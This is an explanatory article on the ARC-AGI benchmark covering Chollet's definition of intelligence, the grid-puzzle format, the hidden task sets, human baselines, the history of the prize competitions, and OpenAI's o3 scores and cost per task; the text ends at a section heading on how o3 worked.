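# ARC-AGI results as evidence for AGI claims and as resolution criteria

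## What ARC-AGI tests, and the definition of intelligence behind it

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each of its puzzles shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new case. People find most of these puzzles easy, but AI systems found them hard for five years. This contrast made the series the best-known public measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's. A second version came out in 2025, and a third, made of small interactive games, in 2026. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024, maintains the tests and verifies scores.

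People cite ARC-AGI scores as evidence that AGI is near or already here, and forecasters use them as criteria for resolving questions and bets. How well the scores serve either purpose depends on what Chollet designed the puzzles to measure, and he based them on a particular theory of intelligence.

### Why skill does not measure intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the puzzles, Chollet (2019) objected to how AI researchers measured progress towards intelligence. They would pick a task such as chess, build a system that beat people at it, and count that as progress. But developers can give a system skill at any one task by programming in their own knowledge of it or by supplying enough data. In the extreme case, a program could look up its moves in a table that lists the best move for every possible chess position, and it would play perfectly without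 having learned anything.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using general abilities that would also help with other tasks. A program that reached the same strength through hand-written rules or millions of recorded games may not have those abilities.

Chollet therefore moved the measurement from the skill to the learning. On his definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that it acquires skill efficiently across some range of tasks. Efficiency here is relative to three things: what the system knew beforehand (its priors), what it saw of the task (its experience), and how far the task forced it beyond what it had seen (the generalization difficulty). Simplified, the formula is:

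```
intelligence = average over tasks of
               [ skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]
```

The full version also weights each task by how much anyone values it, and sums over the different courses of training a system might receive, according to their probability. The terms themselves come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Chollet starts from the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard, and expresses everything else as a share of it:

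- Priors are the share of that solution which the system holds before it meets the task.
- Experience is the share which it picks up from the task's data. Only information that is both relevant and new to the system counts, so showing it the same example a thousand times adds nothing.
- Generalization difficulty is the share still unexplained by the simplest program that fits all the training cases. If fitting the training cases already solves the task, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing to the total.

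In a made-up example, two systems reach the same skill, and so the same accuracy score, on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.5. The first began with 60% of the solution built in and took another 20% from experience, so its value on the task is 0.5 divided by 0.8, or about 0.6. The second began with 10% built in and also took 20% from experience, so its value is 0.5 divided by 0.3, or about 1.7.

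Nobody can calculate these values for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job, and nobody knows how much of a given solution a large language model has already learned from its training text. The formula is better read as a specification for a test. Skill on a test is much better evidence of intelligence than skill at chess was if the test requires few priors, makes them explicit, gives every test-taker the same few examples, and uses only new tasks.

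*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, questions his definition. One speaker doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, while granting that efficient acquisition is a manifestation of it. The other asks what "efficiency" means. Both points are fair. The first limits what any ARC-AGI score could establish, even if the test worked perfectly. The second has had practical consequences, because the 2019 formula counts some resources and ignores others.

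### Core knowledge and the grid puzzles

A test that compares people with machines should start both from roughly the same knowledge, because when a system brings task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score reflects the cleverness of its developers. Chollet took his list of allowed starting knowledge from developmental psychology, particularly Elizabeth Spelke's work on what infants understand with little or no teaching. These core knowledge priors include the ideas that objects hold together, persist and affect one another on contact, and that some things pursue goals. They also include counting, small-number arithmetic and elementary geometry, such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside. The list excludes language. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that English is a cultural artifact, and that a test written in it would penalize both people who do not speak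 it and machines without large stores of text.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version. Each task has a few demonstration pairs, typically three, and one or more test inputs. Each pair consists of an input grid and an output grid. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver sees the demonstration pairs and the test inputs, and must construct each test output, including its size. It gets two attempts at each test input, whereas the 2019 paper allowed three. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, the answer must match the solution exactly in shape, colour and position, so a grid with one wrong cell scores the same as a blank one.

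Here is an invented puzzle in that format, smaller than most real ones. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background.

```
Example 1       Example 2       Example 3       Test
0 2 2 0 0       0 0 0 4 4       6 0 0 0 0       8 0 0 8 0 8
0 2 2 0 3       1 0 0 0 4       0 0 3 3 0       0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0       1 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0       0 7 7 0 0 0
5 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0       6 0 0 0 6       0 7 0 0 0 8

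Output:         Output:         Output:         Output:
2 2 2           4 4             3 3 3 3         ?
```

In the first example, the output is a single row in one colour, so the solver needs a rule for the length and a rule for the colour. The input has three colours besides black, and colour 2 fills the most cells. One rule that fits is to draw one cell for each of these colours, all in the most common one.

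It fits the second example too. There are two colours, and colour 4 covers three cells against two for colour 1.

The third example doesn't fit that rule. Only two colours appear, yet the output has four cells, and its colour is 3 although colour 6 covers more of the grid. The grid contains three single cells of colour 6 and one bar of colour 3, which makes four objects, and the bar is the largest. So the length of the output row is the number of objects, and its colour is that of the largest object. The new rule also gives the right answer for the first two examples.

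The test input contains four isolated cells of colour 8 and one L-shaped object of colour 7. The L is the largest of the five objects, so the answer is a row of five 7s. A solver that had stopped after two examples would have answered with two 8s, which would score nothing, as would a row of four 7s.

The puzzle requires little knowledge beyond what an object is, how to count, and how to tell which of two things is bigger. No example shows a row of five, so copying an earlier output will not work. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether AI systems can reuse the rules they infer, also applies Chollet's terms to the format, treating the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the skill. That mapping leaves out whatever a system learned before the test. In the 2019 formula, long practice on thousands of similar grids would raise the denominator and so lower the system's intelligence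 for a given score. Leaderboard percentages do not account for this practice, an omission that matters a good deal once developers train on the puzzles.

Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. In a New York University study, ten paid online workers tried each public evaluation task, and 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker. Neither result shows how an average person would score, because the first comes from only two people and the second counts a task as solved if just one worker in ten solved it. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) list the lack of a proper human baseline among the first version's weaknesses, and they recruited some 400 members of the public to calibrate the second.

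### The missing term: computing cost

The denominator of Chollet's formula does not include computation. A system that finds the rule in a second on a laptop gets the same value as one that uses a data centre for a week, if both began with the same knowledge and saw the same examples. Chollet left computation out deliberately because he thought using information efficiently was the most useful target for AI research at the time. He named computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that a later version could include.

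Leaving computing budgets out of the score did little harm while entrants' budgets were small, but it became a serious problem when systems began to search for answers during the test. One way to solve a grid puzzle is to generate candidate programs, run each on the demonstration pairs and keep those that reproduce the outputs. With more computing, a system can try more candidates and score higher. Chollet and colleagues estimated that such a method could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by generating, checking and repairing about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks. They concluded that a score can no longer be attributed to a method without also stating its computing budget.

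In 2025, ARC Prize began publishing a cost beside every accuracy figure. Its stated reason, in *ARC-AGI-2*, is that brute-force search could eventually solve the puzzles given unlimited resources, and that this would not be true intelligence. This position is stricter than the 2019 formula, under which an exhaustive search does well if it starts with little knowledge and sees only three examples, because neither priors nor experience grows as the search gets longer. The formula does count as priors the hand-written operations from which many search programs assemble their candidates, but it doesn't penalize the amount of searching.

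Cost distinguishes systems that accuracy alone would rank as equal. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand. But cost is a rough measure, because ARC Prize uses the retail prices that AI companies charge, which can fall without any change in the system. For the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also counts moves. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that cost reflects computing, while the number of moves reflects how much experience of the game a system needed. The number of moves is therefore closer than cost to the denominator in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

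### Public, semi-private and private tasks

A puzzle tests the ability to handle novelty only if it is new to the solver. A person who has seen the answer, or a system trained on it, can score by recall. ARC Prize therefore publishes some tasks and hides others.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Who can see the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Anyone | Learning the format and the core knowledge |
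| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own testing |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize; AI companies receive them during a test | Verified scores for commercial models |
| Private | 100 | 120 | A few trusted people | The yearly offline competition |

ARC Prize has two hidden sets because commercial models and competition entries run in different places. A commercial model usually runs on its developer's servers, so ARC Prize cannot test it without sending the puzzles there. ARC Prize requires the developer to agree to retain none of the data but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time, which is why this set is called "semi-private". Competition entries have to be self-contained. In 2024 they ran on a machine with a single graphics processor, no internet connection and a twelve-hour limit, so the private tasks never left ARC Prize's control. The leading commercial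 models are therefore not tested on the private set. Their headline scores come from the semi-private set or, if the developer ran the test itself, often from the public one.

Scores on the different evaluation sets are not interchangeable. In 2024 ARC Prize noticed that the public evaluation tasks seemed easier than the private ones, although it had meant them to be equally hard. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* offers several possible explanations, including small samples, tasks appearing in training data, and solutions overfitted to the public examples. One entry that year, by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, scored 62.8% on the public evaluation tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. As a rule of thumb, ARC Prize treated a gap of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, but because the public tasks seemed easier, it is unclear how much of this gap came from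 overfitting. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize matched the sets' difficulty for human testers to within about one percentage point, which makes a large gap easier to interpret.

ARC Prize reports a record score only if it was achieved on hidden tasks, a rule it restates in its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Hiding the tasks stops a system from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still train it on large numbers of similar puzzles.

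### Two definitions of AGI

ARC Prize and OpenAI define AGI differently, so the same ARC-AGI score means different things under each definition. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes at length about the power AI will give individuals, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as increasingly concerned with the present. The charter, including its definition of AGI, was still on OpenAI's site in June 2026.

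The first definition concerns learning, while the second, from the charter, concerns output. Under the charter's definition, a company would have AGI once its systems did most paid work better than people, even if it had to spend heavily on data and training for each occupation. ARC Prize calls automating valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, for the reason Chollet gave in 2019.

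Under ARC Prize's definition, a low score is strong evidence against AGI. The puzzles require a skill that ordinary people pick up in minutes, and a system that cannot do the same has failed on one of the skills covered by the word "any" in the definition. A high score is weaker evidence for AGI, because grid puzzles are a tiny part of what people can learn and because a system could solve them without being as efficient as the definition requires.

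Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, an ARC-AGI score is only indirect evidence of AGI. Solving grid puzzles is not itself economically valuable work, and a system could in principle do most jobs well while failing at unfamiliar puzzles. The first two versions of the test also don't require autonomy, since the model only receives a task and returns a grid. Inferring AGI from a score therefore requires assuming that ability on the puzzles goes along with ability at work.

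*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares the main families of AGI definitions, finds that performance-based definitions may be so loose that existing systems already meet them. It also finds that Chollet's may be too narrow, because it is tied to one class of abstract puzzle and the test may measure little beyond aptitude for those puzzles. The second concern applies more to the benchmark than to the definition, which covers any skill and doesn't mention grids. But people cite the benchmark scores, and separate evidence is needed to generalize from grid puzzles to other skills. In 2019, Chollet listed among the test's weaknesses that he had not established its validity, meaning how well it predicts performance on other tasks. He proposed large studies of people, like those psychologists run for intelligence tests, and, once machines could solve the puzzles,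 a study of how well their scores predicted performance on useful work.

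## How ARC-AGI became a public yardstick for AGI, 2020 to November 2024

For more than four years after Chollet published his puzzles, few people in AI had heard of them. The dataset was then called ARC, and a small group of enthusiasts worked on it for modest prizes. In June 2024 Chollet and Knoop offered more than a million dollars in prizes and claimed that progress towards AGI had stalled, citing the low scores of large language models as evidence.

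### The 2020 contest and the quiet years

The first contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had wanted to find out whether anyone could cheat the test. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the contest drew 913 teams for $20,000 in prizes, and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force program search. This method tries sequences of operations from a hand-written library, such as "rotate the grid" or "keep only the largest object", until one sequence reproduces all the demonstration outputs.

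Such a search can find a rule from two or three examples, so it suited the puzzles. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Chollet puts the typical library at 100 to 200 operations. With 150, there are 22,500 two-step programs, about 3.4 million three-step programs and more than 500 million four-step ones.

Different entries solved different puzzles. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) reports in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the top two entries together reached 31%. In a review of the benchmark's weaknesses, ARC Prize (2024) found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team in 2020. All those teams had used some form of brute-force search, so about half of the test could be solved by a method that few people would call intelligent.

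Lab42, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Davos, ran two more contests, the "ARCathons" of 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. By the end of 2023, the best system still solved only about a third of the private tasks.

Language models did worse. Chollet recalled that GPT-3 scored zero on the public tasks in 2020. GPT-4 solved some of the easier tasks, 81 of the 400 in the public training set, in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023). In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), it solved 21% of an easier set and 8% of a harder one, with three attempts at each task. On ARC Prize's semi-private tasks in 2024, GPT-4o scored 5% and Gemini 1.5 scored 4.5%. The semi-private scores are more trustworthy because the public tasks are on GitHub, and language models train on its contents.

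Neither the contests nor the models' failures attracted much notice. Chollet said that researchers gather around benchmarks where someone has already made a breakthrough, and nobody had made one on his. Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, had first read about the puzzles during the pandemic. He came back to them expecting language models to have mastered them, as they had other tests, and was shocked at how little the scores had moved. He asked around and found that very few people in his network knew the benchmark existed.

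### The launch of ARC Prize

ARC Prize opened on 11 June 2024. It promised $500,000, later raised to $600,000, to the first team that scored 85% on the private tasks under the contest's computing limits and published its solution. A smaller set of prizes went to the year's best scores and papers. ARC Prize counted 700 entrants and some 675,000 views on social media within about a day. The organizers also renamed the dataset ARC-AGI, saying they wanted to avoid confusion with other AI benchmarks called ARC. Mitchell disliked the new name because she doubted that solving the puzzles would be a "golden ticket" to AGI.

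ARC Prize opened its home page with "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." It described the puzzles as "easy for humans, but hard for AI" and as "the only formal benchmark of AGI", and called the economic definition of AGI "consensus but wrong". The word "formal" oversells the test, since a score is a plain percentage that leaves out the priors and experience included in Chollet's formula.

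Chollet was more careful in conversation. He told Patel that a system that solved the puzzles from core knowledge alone would probably be a huge milestone, though not necessarily AGI. Patel asked whether the field would be on track for AGI if a model reached 80% within a year. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet answered, but he wanted to see a model do it without training designed to anticipate the hidden tasks. He therefore took a low score as immediate evidence against language models, but would count a high score in their favour only after someone had checked how they got it. His caution about high scores is reasonable, but his reading of low scores assumes that they reflect what a model cannot do.

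### Why low scores counted against language models

In his case against scaling, Chollet told Patel that language models struggle with the puzzles because each task is new. The puzzles require only core knowledge, which he said the models certainly have. He also didn't think the format was to blame, since a grid is small and easy to write out as a sequence of symbols, and a model trained on some of the tasks can solve slight variations of them. He concluded that language models store a vast number of small solution programs and retrieve the one that fits, but cannot put together a new one when none does. More data and larger models only add to the stored programs, so by his account GPT-4 had more skill than its predecessors but the same ability to generalize.

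Four years of results seemed to support this. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, models went from failing school mathematics and general-knowledge tests to scoring near-perfectly on them, while their ARC-AGI scores rose only from zero to 5%. Chollet called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI and estimated that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years by ending the open publication of frontier research and drawing money and attention to a single approach.

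The argument soon entered politics, as California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Knoop thought the bill came from the belief that language models would scale up to AGI, and he later approved of the governor's veto. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that anyone who opposed the bill on those grounds had better be right about scaling. He also thought the bill's requirements were modest, because companies would only have to test models that took at least $100 million to train for dangerous capabilities and take suitable precautions.

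In the interview, Patel raised two objections that have held up. The first was that scores on other benchmarks had also stayed low for years and then climbed suddenly, so nobody could predict the next model's score from a flat line at 5%. The second was that nobody had tried very hard to get good answers out of the best models. Chollet called the first objection an empirical question, and Greenblatt was already trying to get better answers from the models.

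### Sampling programs from GPT-4o

About a week after the launch, Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, reported that he had reached 50% on a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. It had taken him about six days. GPT-4o scores 9% on the public evaluation tasks when it simply answers once. Greenblatt's procedure for each puzzle was this:

1. Show GPT-4o the puzzle as an image and in several text versions, including lists of the connected shapes in each grid, along with handwritten examples of careful reasoning.
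2. Ask it to work out the rule and write it as a Python program, and do so about 5,000 times.
3. Run every program on the demonstration pairs, pick the 12 whose outputs come closest, show GPT-4o where they go wrong, and collect about 3,000 attempted repairs.
4. Take the programs that reproduce all the demonstration outputs, run them on the test input, and submit the three most common answers.

The method is a refinement loop, a procedure that proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. Without the repair step, the method reached 37%. Reaching 50% with first drafts alone would have taken about 100,000 programs per puzzle, so the 3,000 repairs replaced about 95,000 extra drafts. Greenblatt estimated that 70% would need about two million programs per puzzle.

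Greenblatt had first presented the result as a new record, well above the previous best of 34%. He corrected his post because the 34% came from the private tasks, and the earlier system had scored above 50% on the public ones. In a fairer test on the semi-private tasks, ARC Prize reported that his method scored 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle, compared with 42% on the public evaluation tasks. The similar scores suggest that GPT-4o was not relying on answers it had seen in training.

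So the same model scored 5% or 43% on the same hidden tasks, depending on the system built around it. Chollet could fairly say that he had recommended this approach. On launch day he had told Patel that the winning systems would combine a neural network's intuition with program search, and that giving a model a code interpreter was legitimate. Greenblatt thought the result refuted the stronger claim that language models learn nothing at the time of use. He reasoned that a few thousand random Python programs would never include a correct solution, so if a few thousand of GPT-4o's programs do, the model must have worked out most of the rule from the demonstrations before any program was checked. This seems right, and it makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o learns well, because, as Greenblatt admitted, a capable learner would not need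 thousands of tries.

He also found causes of failure that had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o could not reliably read colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12, and it often made off-by-one errors in its code. These failures undercut Chollet's view that the novelty of the tasks was the only obstacle.

Mitchell values ARC as a test of humanlike abstraction, and she criticized Greenblatt's method by comparing it to a chess computer, which makes up for a weak grasp of the position by examining enormous numbers of moves. A solver that is better at abstraction needs to search less. Greenblatt considered ARC-AGI a poor measure of progress towards AI that could transform the economy, because clever engineering could raise the score without improving performance on more important work.

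### Test-time training

The method that led the official competition was test-time training, which continues to adjust a language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, on the demonstrations of each new puzzle before the model answers. Ordinarily the weights stay fixed once training ends, so reading a puzzle's demonstrations doesn't change them.

Three demonstration pairs are too few to train on, so the system first generates more examples from them. For instance, it can take two pairs as given and predict the output of the third, then do the same with rotated and recoloured copies. After training briefly on these examples, it answers the test input, then starts afresh for the next puzzle.

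Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, pioneered this approach on ARC with a model of 240 million parameters, roughly a thousand times smaller than the leading models of the time. The team first trained it on millions of generated puzzles in the ARC style. According to Chollet, the model scored only 1% or 2% without the test-time step, and about 35% with it. He was enthusiastic because the method let a model adapt on the fly, which he said language models could not do. He regarded it as a form of program search. A hand-written search makes long combinations from one or two hundred operations, while Cole's model makes short combinations from millions of patterns learned in training. He was less happy that the model needed millions of practice puzzles, since a five-year-old does not.

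A system that adjusts its weights can predict the output grid directly, without writing a program. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches by training networks of the same design on the same problems, some to write programs and some to predict grids. The two kinds of network solved different puzzles, with program writers doing better where the rule required exact computation or combined several concepts, and grid predictors doing better with fuzzier visual ideas. Using both gave the best results, and the paper won ARC Prize's top award for 2024. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges a joint entry by the two teams, which added test-time training to this combination.

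### The 85% threshold and how people score

By the autumn some of these systems were approaching scores at which the human baseline mattered, and that baseline turned out to be uncertain. Chollet had told Patel that average people "scored about 85", while Knoop described 85% as the lower bound of the human average. Mitchell was not sure where the threshold came from, but she connected it with a New York University study and with ARC Prize's explanation that 85% was high enough to count the benchmark as solved while allowing for its imperfections.

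In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave paid online workers 40 ARC tasks, and participants solved 80% of them on average. Later authors cite 83.8%, which became "84%" or "about 85%" in conversation. All 40 tasks came from the public training set, the easiest part of the collection, whereas the prize depended on the private evaluation tasks. Press reports mixed up the two sets. Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* (2024) compared the best AI's 34% with the 84% that "most humans can solve", although the figures came from different sets.

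Patel had asked on launch day for somebody to repeat the human study. Three months later, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reported results from 1,729 online workers on all 800 public tasks. Each worker usually received five random tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit. About ten people tried each task.

With three attempts, people solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the public evaluation tasks on average. Many participants dropped out partway, so the researchers also calculated the averages assuming that dropouts would have failed, or solved, every task they skipped. That gives a range of 73.3% to 77.2% for the training tasks and 55.9% to 68.9% for the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the number ARC Prize allowed, the average on the evaluation tasks falls to 60.2%.

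The 85% threshold was therefore about 25 points above the average worker's score on the public evaluation tasks, and the private tasks were generally even harder for AI systems. It was a reasonable target for a prize, but it was wrong to call it "the lower bound of the human average".

The slogan "easy for humans" also needs correcting. At least one worker solved 790 of the 800 public tasks, but about ten people tried each task. On the evaluation tasks, a third of the workers solved everything they tried and a sixth solved nothing. Some of the failures may reflect little effort, because workers earned $10 for taking part and only a $1 bonus if they solved and adequately explained one randomly selected task. The pooled human score should be compared with a pooled machine score, which was 49% in 2020, counting every private task that at least one team solved. People did better than machines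 with or without pooling, but by much less than the slogan implied.

### The results of November 2024

The 2024 competition drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams, and the best score on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI achieved that score but chose not to publish its code, which made it ineligible for a prize. The ARChitects, who like MindsAI used test-time training, took first place with 53.5%. Nobody won the grand prize.

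ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard, without prize money, for systems that used commercial models over the internet and had about a thousand times the computing budget of the first. Jeremy Berman, who had set out to extend Greenblatt's approach, led it with a system that raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the semi-private tasks from 14% to 53.6%. His account, *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, starts from the usual interpretation of the low scores, that language models are bad at reasoning about things they were not trained on.

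| Test-taker | Attempts | Public evaluation | Semi-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average online worker (LeGris and colleagues) | 2 | 60.2% | no figure |
| Average online worker (LeGris and colleagues) | 1 | 47.8% | no figure |
| Joint entry of Li's and Akyürek's teams | 2 | 62.8% | 47.5% |
| Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | 2 | 42% | 43% |
| OpenAI o1-preview alone | 1 | 21% | 18% |
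| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 1 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o alone | 1 | 9% | 5% |

On the public evaluation tasks, the best entries had caught up with the average online worker. ARC Prize gave this little prominence, and the comparison calls for caution because the public tasks may have leaked into training data and the joint entry scored 15 points lower on the hidden ones. Nobody had measured average people on the hidden tasks. Still, a score in the fifties could no longer distinguish AI systems from ordinary test-takers. Models working alone remained far behind, although o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored more than three times as high as GPT-4o.

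ARC Prize changed its message in December 2024, writing that "AGI progress is no longer stalled." Knoop credited systems such as o1 that went beyond pure deep learning by adding a form of program search. He reported that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their priorities to work on the benchmark and that several large companies had begun internal projects. He also argued that because ARC-AGI remained unsolved after five months of intense effort, there was strong evidence that no solution yet existed. But the million-dollar contest excluded the strongest commercial models, and the leaderboard that admitted them offered no prize money, so the unclaimed prize was weak evidence of what a leading laboratory could do with its own model and a large budget. OpenAI announced its o3 result later that month.

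## OpenAI's o3 result of December 2024 and its cost per task

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in a livestream on 20 December 2024, before the public could use it. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, joined OpenAI's Sam Altman and Mark Chen to report that o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

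### The test

Chollet published the details the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. At OpenAI's direction, it ran each set twice, once with 6 samples (complete attempts) per task and once with 1,024. AI companies charge by the token, a word fragment that a model reads or writes.

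| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| 400 public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | no figure |
| 400 public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | no figure |

OpenAI's prompt was simpler than the elaborate instructions Greenblatt and Berman used. It began "Find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid." Kamradt's first thought on seeing it was "That's it?", as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* (2024).

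The six-sample run ranked first on ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which limited spending to $10,000. Neither run could win the grand prize because it required a score on the private tasks.

Comparing o3 with GPT-4o exaggerates the improvement. *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024), by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, reproduces Knoop's list of earlier scores, in which o1 scored 32% on its high setting and the more expensive o1 pro scored about 50%. Berman had reached 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the semi-private tasks, o3 with six samples therefore scored about 22 points higher than the best earlier system, which is still a large lead.

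Overfitting to the public evaluation tasks doesn't seem to explain o3's scores. The gap between its public and semi-private scores was seven points with 6 samples and four points with 1,024, and ARC Prize had treated a ten-point gap as the warning sign. However, Mitchell (2024) objected in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the semi-private set's 100 tasks are too few for strong conclusions. A score of 75.7% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points.

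In the livestream transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, Kamradt calls human performance "comparable at 85% threshold" and a score above it a major milestone. That baseline was too high. Average online workers scored 60.2% on the public evaluation tasks, and o3 comfortably passed that even with six samples. The workers' pooled result was still better than o3's, which missed 34 of the 400 tasks even with 1,024 samples.

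### What an answer cost

ARC Prize first estimated that the six-sample run on the 400 public tasks cost $6,677, or about $17 per task. It has since replaced that figure, but the software developer Simon Willison recorded it at the time in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024). The semi-private tasks cost about $20 each. ARC Prize gave no dollar figure for the 1,024-sample runs, only that they used 172 times as much compute. Readers multiplied the six-sample costs by 172 to get roughly $2,900 to $3,400 per task. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, put the whole 1,024-sample semi-private run at about $346,000.

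The token counts can be used to check these sums because they are totals for a whole run. Dividing 33.5 million by 100 tasks and 6 samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample, and so does dividing 5.7 billion by 100 tasks and 1,024 samples. Some coverage mistook the totals for counts per puzzle. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, a reposted press report, says o3 used 33 million tokens on each puzzle at a cost of $17 to $20. The model actually used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle with 6 samples and 57 million with 1,024.

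Willison's extrapolation for the public tasks, 172 times $6,677 or about $1.15 million, is probably about twice the actual cost. The larger run on that set used only 86 times as many tokens as the smaller one, because for some reason o3 wrote much shorter samples in it. At the same price per token, the larger run would have cost about $570,000, or $1,400 per task.

Later estimates differ because ARC Prize changed the price it assumed, while keeping the same token counts. The original $6,677 works out at $60 per million tokens, OpenAI's price for o1's output. In March 2025, with o3 still unreleased, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher. In a TechCrunch story available on BusinessGhana as *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, Knoop explained that o1-pro was a closer match for the amount of computing o3 used. In December 2025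 ARC Prize switched again, to OpenAI's o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens.

| Price assumed | Per million tokens | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | about $3,400 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $200 | about $34,000, usually quoted as $30,000 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

All of these are retail prices, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the runs cost the company. One row of ARC Prize's table still uses the old o1-pro price. It lists the six-sample public run at $66,772, or $167 per task. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per task.

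Even o3's place on the leaderboard depended on the assumed token price. The $10,000 limit applied to the two sets' 500 tasks combined. The two six-sample runs cost about $8,700 at $60 per million tokens and would have cost about $11,600 at $80.

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. At the December 2024 and December 2025 prices, o3 cost four or five times as much as a person when it used 6 samples, and between 700 and 900 times as much when it used 1,024. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, found the larger run preposterous. He calculated that o3 had written about 43 million words per puzzle, close to the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, for puzzles that his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes (Ord 2025).

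Models and people can be compared by computation as well as by price. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, pointed out that people solve these puzzles with a brain that performs perhaps 10^15 operations per second, and that the harder ones take them minutes. By her reckoning, a person uses little money or energy to solve a puzzle but a lot of computation. She was commenting on the idea that a system should solve a task for $0.10, and she thought a general-purpose system might have to be well beyond human ability to do that.

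### How o3 worked

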